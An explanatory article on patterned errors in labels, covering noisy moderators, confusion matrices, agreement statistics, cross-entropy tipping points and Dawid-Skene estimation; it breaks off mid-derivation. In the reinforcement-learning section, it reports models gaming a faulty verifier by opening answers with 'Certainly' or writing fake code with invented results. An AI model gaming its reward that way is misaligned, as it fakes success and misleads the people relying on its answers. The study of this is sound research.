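# Learning from annotators and sources that err in a pattern

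## What does it mean for a source to disagree in a pattern?

Supervised learning trains a model on labeled examples, such as a photograph labeled "cat" or a comment labeled "toxic", so that it can predict the labels of items outside the training set. The labels come from people or automated sources, all of which make mistakes. Many of these mistakes follow a pattern, although machine learning has commonly treated them as noise that enough data will average away. A person who misunderstands an instruction will keep making the same mistake, and a model trained on that person's labels learns the misunderstanding too.

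A source is anything that supplies labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) allows for people, previously trained models and fixed decision rules; here, "annotator" means a person. Calling a source wrong requires a reference, which is a set of answers that somebody has better reason to trust, such as expert labels or computed solutions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that nobody would need annotators if true answers were available for every item, so in practice teams treat expert labels on a subset as the truth. Those experts can also err, so "error" here means departure from a reference, which is only a stand-in for the truth.

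Suppose a platform pays moderators to mark comments as toxic or not toxic. The reference is a panel of experts, whose policy is that a comment quoting a slur to object to it is not toxic. Most of the moderators apply that policy, but some mark every comment that contains a slur. They ignore the distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. A good deal of software also fails to make this distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites earlier work in which toxicity classifiers flagged people who had repeated an insult only to say that they had deleted it.

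Newer systems have the same problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems, half of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled each post as derogatory or as reclaimed, meaning that the community had adopted the word for its own use. No system reliably agreed with these labels. Reclaiming a slur differs from quoting one, but in both cases the word alone does not determine the correct label.

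### From random slips to patterned errors

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, groups the standard mathematical models of label error by what the chance of a wrong label can depend on. In the simplest model, each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, regardless of the comment or its true class. An example is a moderator whose finger slips on one comment in twenty.

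When errors depend on the true class, we need two rates to describe them, the share of harmless comments marked toxic and the share of toxic comments marked harmless. A moderator who would rather remove too much than too little has a high first rate and a low second one. The usual condition is that the two rates sum to less than one, so either rate can exceed one half.

If the error depends on the item, the flip probability becomes a function η(x) of the comment x. Sarcasm and missing context both raise it. Under Massart noise, η(x) stays under a fixed bound below one half for every x, so even the hardest comment is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one.

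The error may also depend on the source. Diochnos notes that there is no universal condition on the error rates in this case, only assumptions about particular sources. Diochnos also notes that crowdsourcing, labelling rules and automated labellers may all be "both noisy and systematically biased".

An error is patterned if someone could predict it from the item, its true class or the identity of the source. The slur-marking moderator's errors depend on both the item and the source. This person errs as rarely as a careful colleague on comments without a slur but always mislabels a harmless comment that quotes one, so η(x) = 1 for those comments, far outside Massart's bound. Whether the bound holds for the whole pool of labels depends on how many moderators follow the same rule. If the platform sends each comment to one moderator at random and three in ten follow the slur rule, the flip rate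 on harmless comments that quote a slur is at least 0.3 and the bound can still hold, but it fails if six in ten follow the rule.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one of six annotators gave the anti-immigrant label to 34–37% of items, while the others gave it to 16–29%. All six labelled the same 200 items in the pilot phase, so the gap there cannot be due to differences in the items they received. Such rates show that a source differs from the others, but not whether it is wrong. Language models can also differ in a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the examples of a model that scores texts higher than people do, or that repeatedly misclassifies particular topics.

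### Private errors and shared ones

A private error belongs to one source, while a shared error is a patterned error that several sources make on the same items. The distinction matters when sources vote. If five moderators each err on 20% of comments, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on about 6%. But if three of the five follow the slur rule, the majority is wrong on every harmless comment that quotes a slur, and adding more moderators from the same training course would only enlarge that majority.

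The same thing happens outside content moderation. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with datasets mined from scientific papers. In these datasets, a single misread digit produces a value outside the cluster of correct ones, which outnumber it. But if a unit convention is misread the same way in every paper, the resulting wrong values can outnumber the correct ones. No purely statistical test can then tell which values are correct, so fixing the error requires physics or knowledge of where each value originated.

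### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix can describe a source whose errors depend on the true class, which a single accuracy figure cannot. For each true class, it gives the probability that the source assigns each possible label. With two classes, the matrix has four entries, and a perfect source has ones for the correct labels and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose that half of the comments on the platform are toxic, and that slurs appear in 60% of the toxic comments and are quoted in 20% of the harmless ones. A careful moderator labels 95% of the comments in each class correctly. The slur-marking moderator is equally accurate on comments without slurs.

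| Moderator | True class | Marks "toxic" | Marks "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Careful | Not toxic | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Random | Toxic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random | Not toxic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marks every slur | Toxic | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Marks every slur | Not toxic | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The 0.24 combines the harmless comments that quote a slur, all of which the moderator gets wrong, with a 5% error rate on the other harmless comments (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05). The moderator is right 87% of the time overall, but never on harmless comments that quote a slur. The matrix doesn't show this pattern. A colleague who caught 98% of the toxic comments and marked a random 24% of the harmless ones as toxic would have the same four numbers. To tell the two apart, somebody has to split the harmless comments into those with a slur and those without, which requires already suspecting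 that slurs matter.

A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows how high average accuracy can hide systematic errors. Three artificial annotators labelled outcomes, and a regression on each one's labels estimated the effect of a drug. The least accurate annotator erred at random, which pulled the estimate toward zero. The other two were more accurate, but their systematic errors biased the estimates more, in one case making the drug look safer than it was.

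### A source that is reliably wrong

A moderator who confuses the two buttons might label only 10% of comments correctly. Anyone who knows about the mix-up can reverse the labels, which makes them as useful as those of a colleague who is right on 90%.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) makes this precise by scoring annotators with (α + β − 1)², where α is the probability that an annotator marks a toxic comment as toxic and β is the probability that the annotator marks a harmless one as harmless. An annotator who answers without looking is equally likely to answer "toxic" for both classes, so α + β = 1 and the score is zero. The careful moderator in the table scores 0.81 and the random one zero. A moderator who inverted all of the careful one's answers would have α = β = 0.05 and would also score 0.81, since squaring removes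 the sign.

Information theory gives the same symmetry in bits. On a balanced two-class task, an observer who has seen no label is uncertain by exactly one bit. If a source is right with probability p, equally in both classes, one label removes

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This comes to about 0.53 bits at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves H unchanged. At p = 0.5 it is zero. A "toxic" label from the 90% source means the item is nine times as likely to be toxic as not, while the same label from the 10% source means it is nine times as likely to be non-toxic.

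The proviso matters because a platform that takes the 10% source at face value collects nine wrong labels in ten and cannot detect the inversion from that source's labels alone. It needs trusted answers or other sources for comparison, and other sources help only while most of them are sound. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) scored annotators by how hard their labels were to infer from everyone else's. In its simulations, the scores of annotators who flipped the true label were symmetric about a flip rate of one half, with the fully random annotator as the worst case. Performance fell considerably only when a large proportion of the adversarial annotators consistently flipped the correct label. The conditions Diochnos lists, that η is below one half and that the two class rates sum to less than one, rule out an inverted source by assumption.

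The moderator who marks every comment containing a slur as toxic differs from one who inverts labels. On comments with a slur, this moderator answers "toxic" whether or not the comment is toxic, so the label carries no information about the truth and flipping it would recover nothing. On the remaining comments, the label is as good as a careful moderator's. A consistent error is informative only where the answer still varies with the truth. Someone who knows the slur rule can tell which of this moderator's labels to trust and which comments need another source.

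### Why agreement is not correctness

Reference answers are expensive, so annotation teams usually measure how often annotators agree with one another. They commonly use Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

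Kappa cannot detect an error that annotators share, and may even be higher because of it. With the figures used above, and slips that are independent between people, two careful moderators reach a kappa of 0.81, while two slur-marking moderators reach 0.88. The slur-marking moderators agree more because they apply the same mechanical rule to every comment with a slur, and a mechanical rule leaves less room for slips than judgment does. A team that ranked its moderators by agreement would therefore place the slur-marking pair above the careful pair.

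Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They argue that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning repeatability, but little evidence of validity, because annotators can misread a concept in the same way. There is also no safe threshold for agreement. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta challenged the convention that a kappa of 0.8 makes data fit for use. They simulated coders who overused one label and trained a classifier on the resulting data. When the features predicted the true labels only weakly, the classifier's measured accuracy could be spuriously high even with kappa above 0.8, because the test labels contained the same overuse.

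### What belief conflict adds

In a belief conflict, a source disagrees with the reference because it applies a different rule or holds a different belief. The most practical consequence of a belief conflict is that the source would give the same answer if asked again, which the usual picture of label noise leaves out.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits an annotator's error into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and momentary noise that changes from one trial to the next. In one of its examples, a distracted annotator judges the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, marking it true on one occasion and false on another. In another example, an annotator without the medical knowledge twice marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. For tasks such as toxicity, the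 paper adds a term for the way a particular annotator reads a particular item. The slur rule fits this last term because it doesn't affect the moderator's other judgments.

Chew and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 500 items of a language-inference task with four annotators. Errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), then between annotators (0.30) and between trials (0.22). Four annotators is a small sample. The model counted departures from the consensus as errors, so a misreading shared by all four would not have been counted.

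Asking the same person again reduces only momentary errors. If a moderator who slips on 5% of comments judges each one three times with fresh attention, the majority answer is wrong on about 0.7%. The slur-marking moderator will be wrong about a comment that quotes a slur every time, however often they are asked. Real toxicity labels seem closer to the second case than a noise model would suggest. When the main annotator for *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French toxicity dataset, relabelled 500 comments, 97–98% of the labels stayed the same, while a second annotator agreed with the first on about 90%. *Consistency is Key* (2023) interprets this combination of consistent individuals who differ from each other as a sign of differing perspectives, which may or may not be mistakes.

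Annotators can agree that a comment quotes a slur and still hold different beliefs about whether to remove it. The annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the dataset behind Chance and Chang's audit, answered one question about how a slur was being used, with "quote" among the options, and a separate one about whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech. Beliefs can also make annotators flag less. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, report a finding by Sap and colleagues that conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black slurs.

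If repetition fails, explaining the policy may well work with people, at least where the problem was a misunderstanding. The evidence for models is less encouraging. Chance and Chang gave systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, and only the systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to them at all. Even in those systems, the definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

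## What does a model learn from patterned errors if it treats them as correct?

Standard training treats every label as correct and adjusts the model to make the labels in the dataset more probable, whoever supplied them. With enough data, the model reproduces how often each label occurs for a given kind of item, including wrong labels. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the wrong ones agree with each other.

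### Cross-entropy reproduces the labels

Classifiers and language models usually train by minimising cross-entropy. For an item x, the model outputs a probability p(y|x) for every possible label y. The loss on a training example is −log p of the label in the dataset, so it is small if the model gave that label a high probability. Let q(y|x) be the share of label y among all the labels that the sources would give to x. The average loss on x is then

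−Σ q(y|x) log p(y|x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of the labels. It depends only on the sources, so training cannot change it. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the label shares q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the label shares, whatever the true label is.

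This assumes a model flexible enough to represent q and enough data to estimate it. Many datasets hold one label per item, so in practice the model pools items with similar features, and q is the share of each label within each group. A less flexible model has to accept mistakes on some items to avoid mistakes on others, and wrong labels can change which mistakes it accepts. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that when label noise is not uniform, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels may not be the one that best fits the clean labels.

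Suppose a task has five classes, and sources mislabel an item 60% of the time even though its true class is not in doubt. If the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong classes, the true label has a 40% share and each wrong label has 15%. If the errors all fall on one wrong class, the true label still has 40%, but that wrong label has 60%. A model that learns these shares and answers with its most probable label will be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the sources' error rate is the same. A model that samples its answers from its probabilities, as language models often do, will be wrong 60% of the time in both cases.

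More generally, if errors occur at a total rate ε and are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the true class is the most common label as long as 1 − ε > ε/s, or ε < s/(s + 1).

| Wrong classes that share the errors | True label's share at 60% errors | Each wrong label's share | Error rate at which the true class loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 67% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 50% |

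Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) call this rate the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. Accuracy on clean test labels stayed high until roughly the predicted rate, then fell steeply.

Work on image classifiers had already shown that the true label needs to be only slightly more common than any false one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples to a dataset of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. About 11 labels in 101 were then correct, compared with 10 if all the labels had been random, and a network trained on them still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. Skewing the errors towards particular wrong digits made little difference until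 the most common false label was almost as frequent as the true one. Noisier datasets did have to contain more correct labels for the network to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 with ten random labels per correct one and 10,000 with fifty.

### A low error rate can hide a local majority

The tipping point applies to each kind of item separately, so a dataset's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether it has been reached. Suppose again that the platform sends each comment to one moderator at random. If three moderators in ten follow the slur rule, about 34% of the labels on harmless comments that quote a slur will be "toxic" (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05). The model learns that probability, so a platform with a cutoff of 50% would leave the comments up, while a more cautious platform with a cutoff of 30% would remove them all.

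If six in ten follow the rule, the share rises to 62% and the model classifies every such comment as toxic. Yet only about 10% of all the platform's labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all comments, the most probable label would be correct for every comment.

Oyen and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data. When they flipped the labels of normally easy items, those far from the true boundary between classes, accuracy dropped significantly at overall error rates of only 10% and 20%.

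Could a cleverer training method recover the truth from the same labels? Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, show that where the majority of labels is wrong, no method can guarantee it. They define a relative signal strength, which for two classes is

(q − ½) / (m − ½), or zero if this is negative,

where m is the probability of a class under the true labels and q its probability under the noisy ones. For harmless comments that quote a slur, m = 1 for "not toxic". With three slur-marking moderators in ten, q is 0.665 and the signal strength is 0.33. In their bounds, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is proportional to 1 divided by the signal strength, and to 1/√n for n labels. A strength of one third therefore calls for about nine times as many labels to get the same guarantee.

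With six in ten, q falls to 0.38 and the signal strength is zero. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the data would look much the same if quoting a slur really were toxic. Zhu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the worst-case error of any method trained only on the noisy labels includes a part that no amount of data removes. They also prove that ignoring the noise comes close to the best achievable worst case, so a team that trains on uncorrected labels is not necessarily careless. If the majority is wrong, the correction has to come from knowledge outside the labels.

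One popular way to clean data treats examples with a high loss as probably mislabelled. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) justifies this by proving that, among examples with the same observed label, the network that minimises cross-entropy has a lower loss on the correctly labelled ones. The theorem requires that each class keep its own label more often than it swaps labels with any other class. When six in ten moderators mark slurs as toxic, the ordering reverses on the comments that quote a slur. The wrong label "toxic" has a loss of −ln 0.62 = 0.48, while the right one has a loss of 0.97, so a team that discarded high-loss examples would discard the careful moderators' correct labels.

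### Damage below the tipping point

Concentrated errors can also hurt when the true label is still the most common one for each class. The 50% tipping point applies to items whose class is certain. Suppose an ambiguous item belongs to class A with probability 0.55 and to class B with probability 0.45. If 20% of A's labels go to B and 20% of B's go to a third class, A's share falls to 0.44 and B's rises to 0.47. The answer changes from A to B at an error rate far below one half.

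Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label errors with errors concentrated on plausible wrong options. They used a 395-million-parameter model that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Trained on clean labels, it scored 86.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered the score by 3.4 points. Replacing the same 20% with the wrong option that the clean model rated most plausible lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs on text and labels written by a language model, and the choice of wrong option drew on the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. No run assigned the errors to one fixed but implausible option, so it is unclear whether the extra harm came from the errors agreeing with each other or from their plausibility. A simpler word-based classifier,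 which needed little enough compute to run at every noise level, lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% concentrated errors.

Khan and Misri planted these errors, whereas Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied errors that arose naturally. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, they had large language models mark the names of people, places and other entities in text, then trained smaller models on the results. On one dataset, OntoNotes, the large model scored 66.2 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and spurious names. The smaller model trained on its labels scored 65.5, and would have reached 82.0 with clean labels. On all four datasets, the smaller model scored within about three points of the model that labelled its data. If the large model's errors had been scattered, the smaller one should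 have averaged many of them away and clearly outscored it, but it did not do so on any of the four. Similar scores do not, however, prove that the two models made the same mistakes.

### When true and false answers are equally common

If half the labels on an item are true and half are false, the derivation predicts a tie. Some researchers have wondered whether networks still lean towards the truth, since one correct rule explains many examples while unrelated errors have to be memorised one by one. On this view, a false rule that is as simple as the true one should do just as well. Krestnikov (2026) tested this view in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, later revised as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

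Krestnikov trained small language models, with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, from scratch. This avoids a complication with larger pretrained models, which may already have learned the answers. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, each wrong solution contained one plausible slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

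The score is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives to the correct solution and every error that the generator could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%, so 50% is the null value.

A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution to random errors 59.0% of the time. When the errors followed one coherent false rule, it preferred the correct solution 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly, the figures were 59.4% and 50.1%. The preference for correct solutions was therefore about nine points above an even split when errors were random, and it disappeared when they followed a rule.

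The smaller models complicate this finding, scoring 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, in order of size, against random errors on the main corpus. These scores do not show that small models prefer falsehood, because a model that has not learned the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong strings, all of which count against the correct one. In a related experiment with no false solutions in the training data, the smallest model scored only 64.1% out of a possible 100%, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million parameters.

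### Why pairwise scoring exaggerates the effect

The first version of the paper reported much larger effects because it relied on pair accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one sampled wrong solution.

Pair accuracy would differ sharply between random and coherent errors even if training did not favour the truth at all. A model with no preference between true and false answers might give half its probability to the correct solution and divide the other half equally among ten possible errors, 5% each. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single error, so pair accuracy is 100%. If there is only one false rule, the whole of the false half goes to a single error, and pair accuracy falls to chance, or 50%.

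In Krestnikov's data, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs but gave it only 59.0% of the probability. For the smallest model, the figures were 72% and 18.6%. According to Krestnikov, pairwise comparisons overstated the margin above chance by a factor of three to four.

The flaw also undermines a test on real text. Krestnikov replaced names and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a consistent mapping. After random replacement, models preferred the original paragraph in about 70% of pairs. This does not show a preference for the truth, because a typical paragraph had eight replacements, and so many false versions are possible that a model with no such preference would still prefer the original in nearly every pair. Only the result for the consistent mapping is interpretable, since that mapping yields a single false version.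 Models preferred the original in 46–49% of those pairs, close to the rate expected with no preference for the truth.

Pair accuracy still measures something useful. In the five-class example, the true label came first because the errors were divided, and that benefits a user who takes the model's top answer. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models generate their most probable solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. But such a gap can arise because random errors are divided among many strings, even if the models have no preference for correct answers.

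### Predictable errors

If false answers survive training because they are consistent, scattered errors should survive too once they are predictable. Krestnikov's most informative experiment keeps the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changes how one is chosen from it. The choice is random in one version, while in the other, learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines the wrong answer through a ten-entry table. The models used a newer architecture, Qwen3, and ranged from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

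| Share of probability on the correct answer (%) | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong answer | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Wrong answer depends on one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| No wrong answers in training | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The null in this experiment is between 50% and 51.3%. With random errors, the correct answer's share was above the null at every model size, while errors that depended on one digit pushed it below. When the errors depended on two or three digits, a pattern the models learned less well, the share was near 49% at 474 million parameters. When they depended on every number in the problem, a pattern no model learned, the share was 54.8%, about the same as with random errors.

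The slur rule belongs at the predictable end of this range because the moderator's label can be predicted from a single word in the comment. However, a share below 50% could mean either that the models had come to favour the false system or only that they were less confident of the correct answer, and the saved results cannot separate the two explanations. When compared only with the wrong answer used in the corpus, the correct answer still had a 65.1% share at 474 million parameters.

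### Frequency

With a single coherent rule, each problem has only one wrong answer, so pair accuracy is a fair measure. Krestnikov varied the mix for the smallest model. When 40% of solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% at 30/70 and 90% at 20/80. The derivation predicts the direction of this preference, since a model that matched the 40/60 frequencies perfectly would always rank the false solution first. At that mix, the model still preferred the correct solution in 28% of pairs, presumably because so small a model learns the frequencies imperfectly.

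Random errors had a different effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. This result rests on two training runs. The comparison suggests that a platform's careful moderators can outweigh a larger number of colleagues who err at random, but not a larger number who share a mistaken rule.

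### What Krestnikov withdrew

The revised paper retracts three claims from the first version, including the claim that the preference for truth grows steadily with the complexity of the false system. Pair accuracy had risen from 46.6% to 88.3% as the number of competing false rules went from one to ten, but the correct answer's share of probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Pair accuracy rose only because the false answers were divided among more strings.

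Another experiment made one false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so making the false rule more complex didn't raise the share here either. Krestnikov also withdrew two claims. One was that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, which turned out to happen because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The other was that the preference appears at every model size.

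The 55.6% result comes from a single false rule with one constant. That rule should have tied with the truth, but the correct answer stayed ahead of it at all four model sizes. Krestnikov has no explanation and leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome. "A consistent error competes on equal terms" therefore summarizes most of the experiments well but does not always hold.

Compression, the explanation in the paper's title, is also still an interpretation. A learnable error is easier to predict and takes less space to store, and the experiments do not separate the two. In one variant, solutions included steps that checked the results of a coherent false rule, and pair accuracy at the smallest size rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. This suggests that a false rule does worse when it conflicts with other things the model has to predict, but Krestnikov did not measure the false rule's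 share of probability in this variant.

One author did all of this work, using planted errors and models far smaller than commercial ones. The billion-parameter results come from two runs per condition, or in some cases one. An older GPT-2 design with 413 million parameters showed almost no preference against random errors (51.2%), so the architecture may matter. The share of probability can be computed only where someone can list every possible error, which largely limits it to formal mathematics.

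In ordinary text, true and false statements also differ in style, which Krestnikov's corpora held constant. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained pretrained models on conflicting facts. The models, especially the larger ones, learned more readily from formal, correctly spelled text. They appeared to favour features that usually accompany agreement with the rest of the data. A model may therefore learn a false belief written in polished prose more readily than the belief's frequency alone would predict.

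### When the model can seek out the errors

In supervised training, the dataset fixes how often a patterned error occurs, but in reinforcement learning the error can become more common as training goes on. The model writes answers, an automated checker called a verifier labels each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers labeled right more likely. As the model changes, so do the answers the verifier labels.

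Random verifier errors mostly slow learning down. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that they scale the learning signal by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ is the rate at which it rejects right ones. When both rates are 20%, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. If the errors instead depend on a property of the answer, such as a keyword, the model can learn to produce or avoid that property.

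In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and patterned errors to a verifier for sums of decimal numbers and used it to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors delayed learning but hardly affected final performance. A verifier that rejected correct answers containing a certain formatting symbol had the same effect, because the model stopped using the symbol.

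Wrongly accepted answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and improvement stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model began its solutions with that word and levelled off below its potential. When it accepted anything containing "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the verifier very rarely accepted wrong answers at first, because training made those errors common.

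## How can a source's reliability be estimated from the labels alone?

The direct way to measure a source's error rate is to compare its labels with reference answers, which cost money. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, add that annotators tend to discuss test questions, so their test scores can overstate their accuracy on the job. Sources that are usually right must usually agree, and under some assumptions their agreement rates are enough to work out each one's accuracy without reference answers.

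### Three sources and no answers

Suppose three moderators label the same comments as toxic or not toxic. Each moderator is equally accurate on toxic and non-toxic comments, and errs independently of the others. Moderators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the comments, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Nobody knows the true labels.

With two classes, two moderators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate is

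a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The algebra is simpler with q = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. Replacing each p with (1 + q)/2 gives a₁₂ = (1 + q₁q₂)/2, so

2a₁₂ − 1 = q₁q₂.

Twice the agreement rate minus 1 is therefore the product of the two q values. The three agreement rates give three equations:

- q₁q₂ = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- q₁q₃ = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
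- q₂q₃ = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If q₁ is 0.8, then q₂ is 0.6 and q₃ is 0.4, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

But q₁ could also be −0.8, which makes q₂ −0.6 and q₃ −0.4. Moderators with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other at the same rates, because reversing everyone's labels doesn't change which moderators agree. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show that when the two classes are equally common, both solutions predict the same frequency for every combination of labels, so collecting more labels cannot distinguish them.

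We need information from outside the labels to choose between a solution and its mirror image, in which every q has the opposite sign. Joglekar and colleagues assume that every source errs less than half the time. Bonald and Combes assume only that the average q is positive, which allows a few sources to be wrong more often than right. If the third moderator were right 30% of the time, the agreement rates would be 74%, 34% and 38%, which would give q values of either 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4 or −0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. Only the first set has a positive average. If the classes are unequal, knowing that toxic comments are the rarer class would also be enough, because the mirror solution makes them the more common one.

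The method needs at least three sources that do better or worse than chance. With only two such sources, the labels determine the product of their q values but not each value. A product of 0.48, for example, fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%. Adding a third source that guesses at random doesn't help separate their accuracies, because it agrees with each of them half the time whatever those accuracies are.

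### The cost of doing without answers

Agreement rates from a finite sample are uncertain, and the division magnifies the uncertainty. Joglekar and colleagues derived confidence intervals that account for this. Their formula gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the first moderator's estimated accuracy when the three moderators label 100 comments. Checking that moderator against 100 reference answers would reduce the standard error to 3 points. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore takes about seven times as many comments to reach the same precision in this example.

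The number of items needed rises steeply as sources get worse. According to the bounds that Bonald and Combes prove, halving all the q values multiplies this number by about sixteen, whatever the method. Their algorithm reduces the problem by choosing, for each source, the two other sources whose labels are most strongly correlated with each other, and applying the three-source formula to that trio. It then determines the signs.

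Once the accuracies are known, the best way to combine the labels is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). The three moderators get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The second and third together outweigh the first, 2.23 to 2.20, so the weighted vote always agrees with a simple majority. If the third moderator's accuracy were 65%, that moderator's weight would fall to 0.62, and the first moderator would decide every case. A source with an accuracy of 30% gets a weight of −0.85, which amounts to reversing its labels.

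### The Dawid-Skene model

A moderator who removes too much errs more often on harmless comments than on toxic ones, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to describe the moderator's errors. The standard model for such sources comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate observers' error rates from patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

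In the Dawid-Skene model, each item has a true class, which is class k with probability πₖ. Each source j has its own confusion matrix, where θⱼ(l|k) is the probability that it assigns label l to an item of class k. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true class is fixed, one source's error doesn't help predict another's. This assumption is false if several moderators follow the same mistaken rule.

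If yᵢⱼ is the label that source j gave to item i, the probability of all the observed labels, called the likelihood, is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ|k).

The inner product runs over the sources that labelled item i. The sum over k weights each possible class by its probability, because the item's true class is unknown. The goal is to find the class shares and confusion matrices that maximize L.

That would be easy if the true classes were known, since anyone could count how often each source gave each label to each class. It would also be easy to infer the classes if the confusion matrices were known. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two problems. The expectation step, or E-step, uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that item i belongs to class k:

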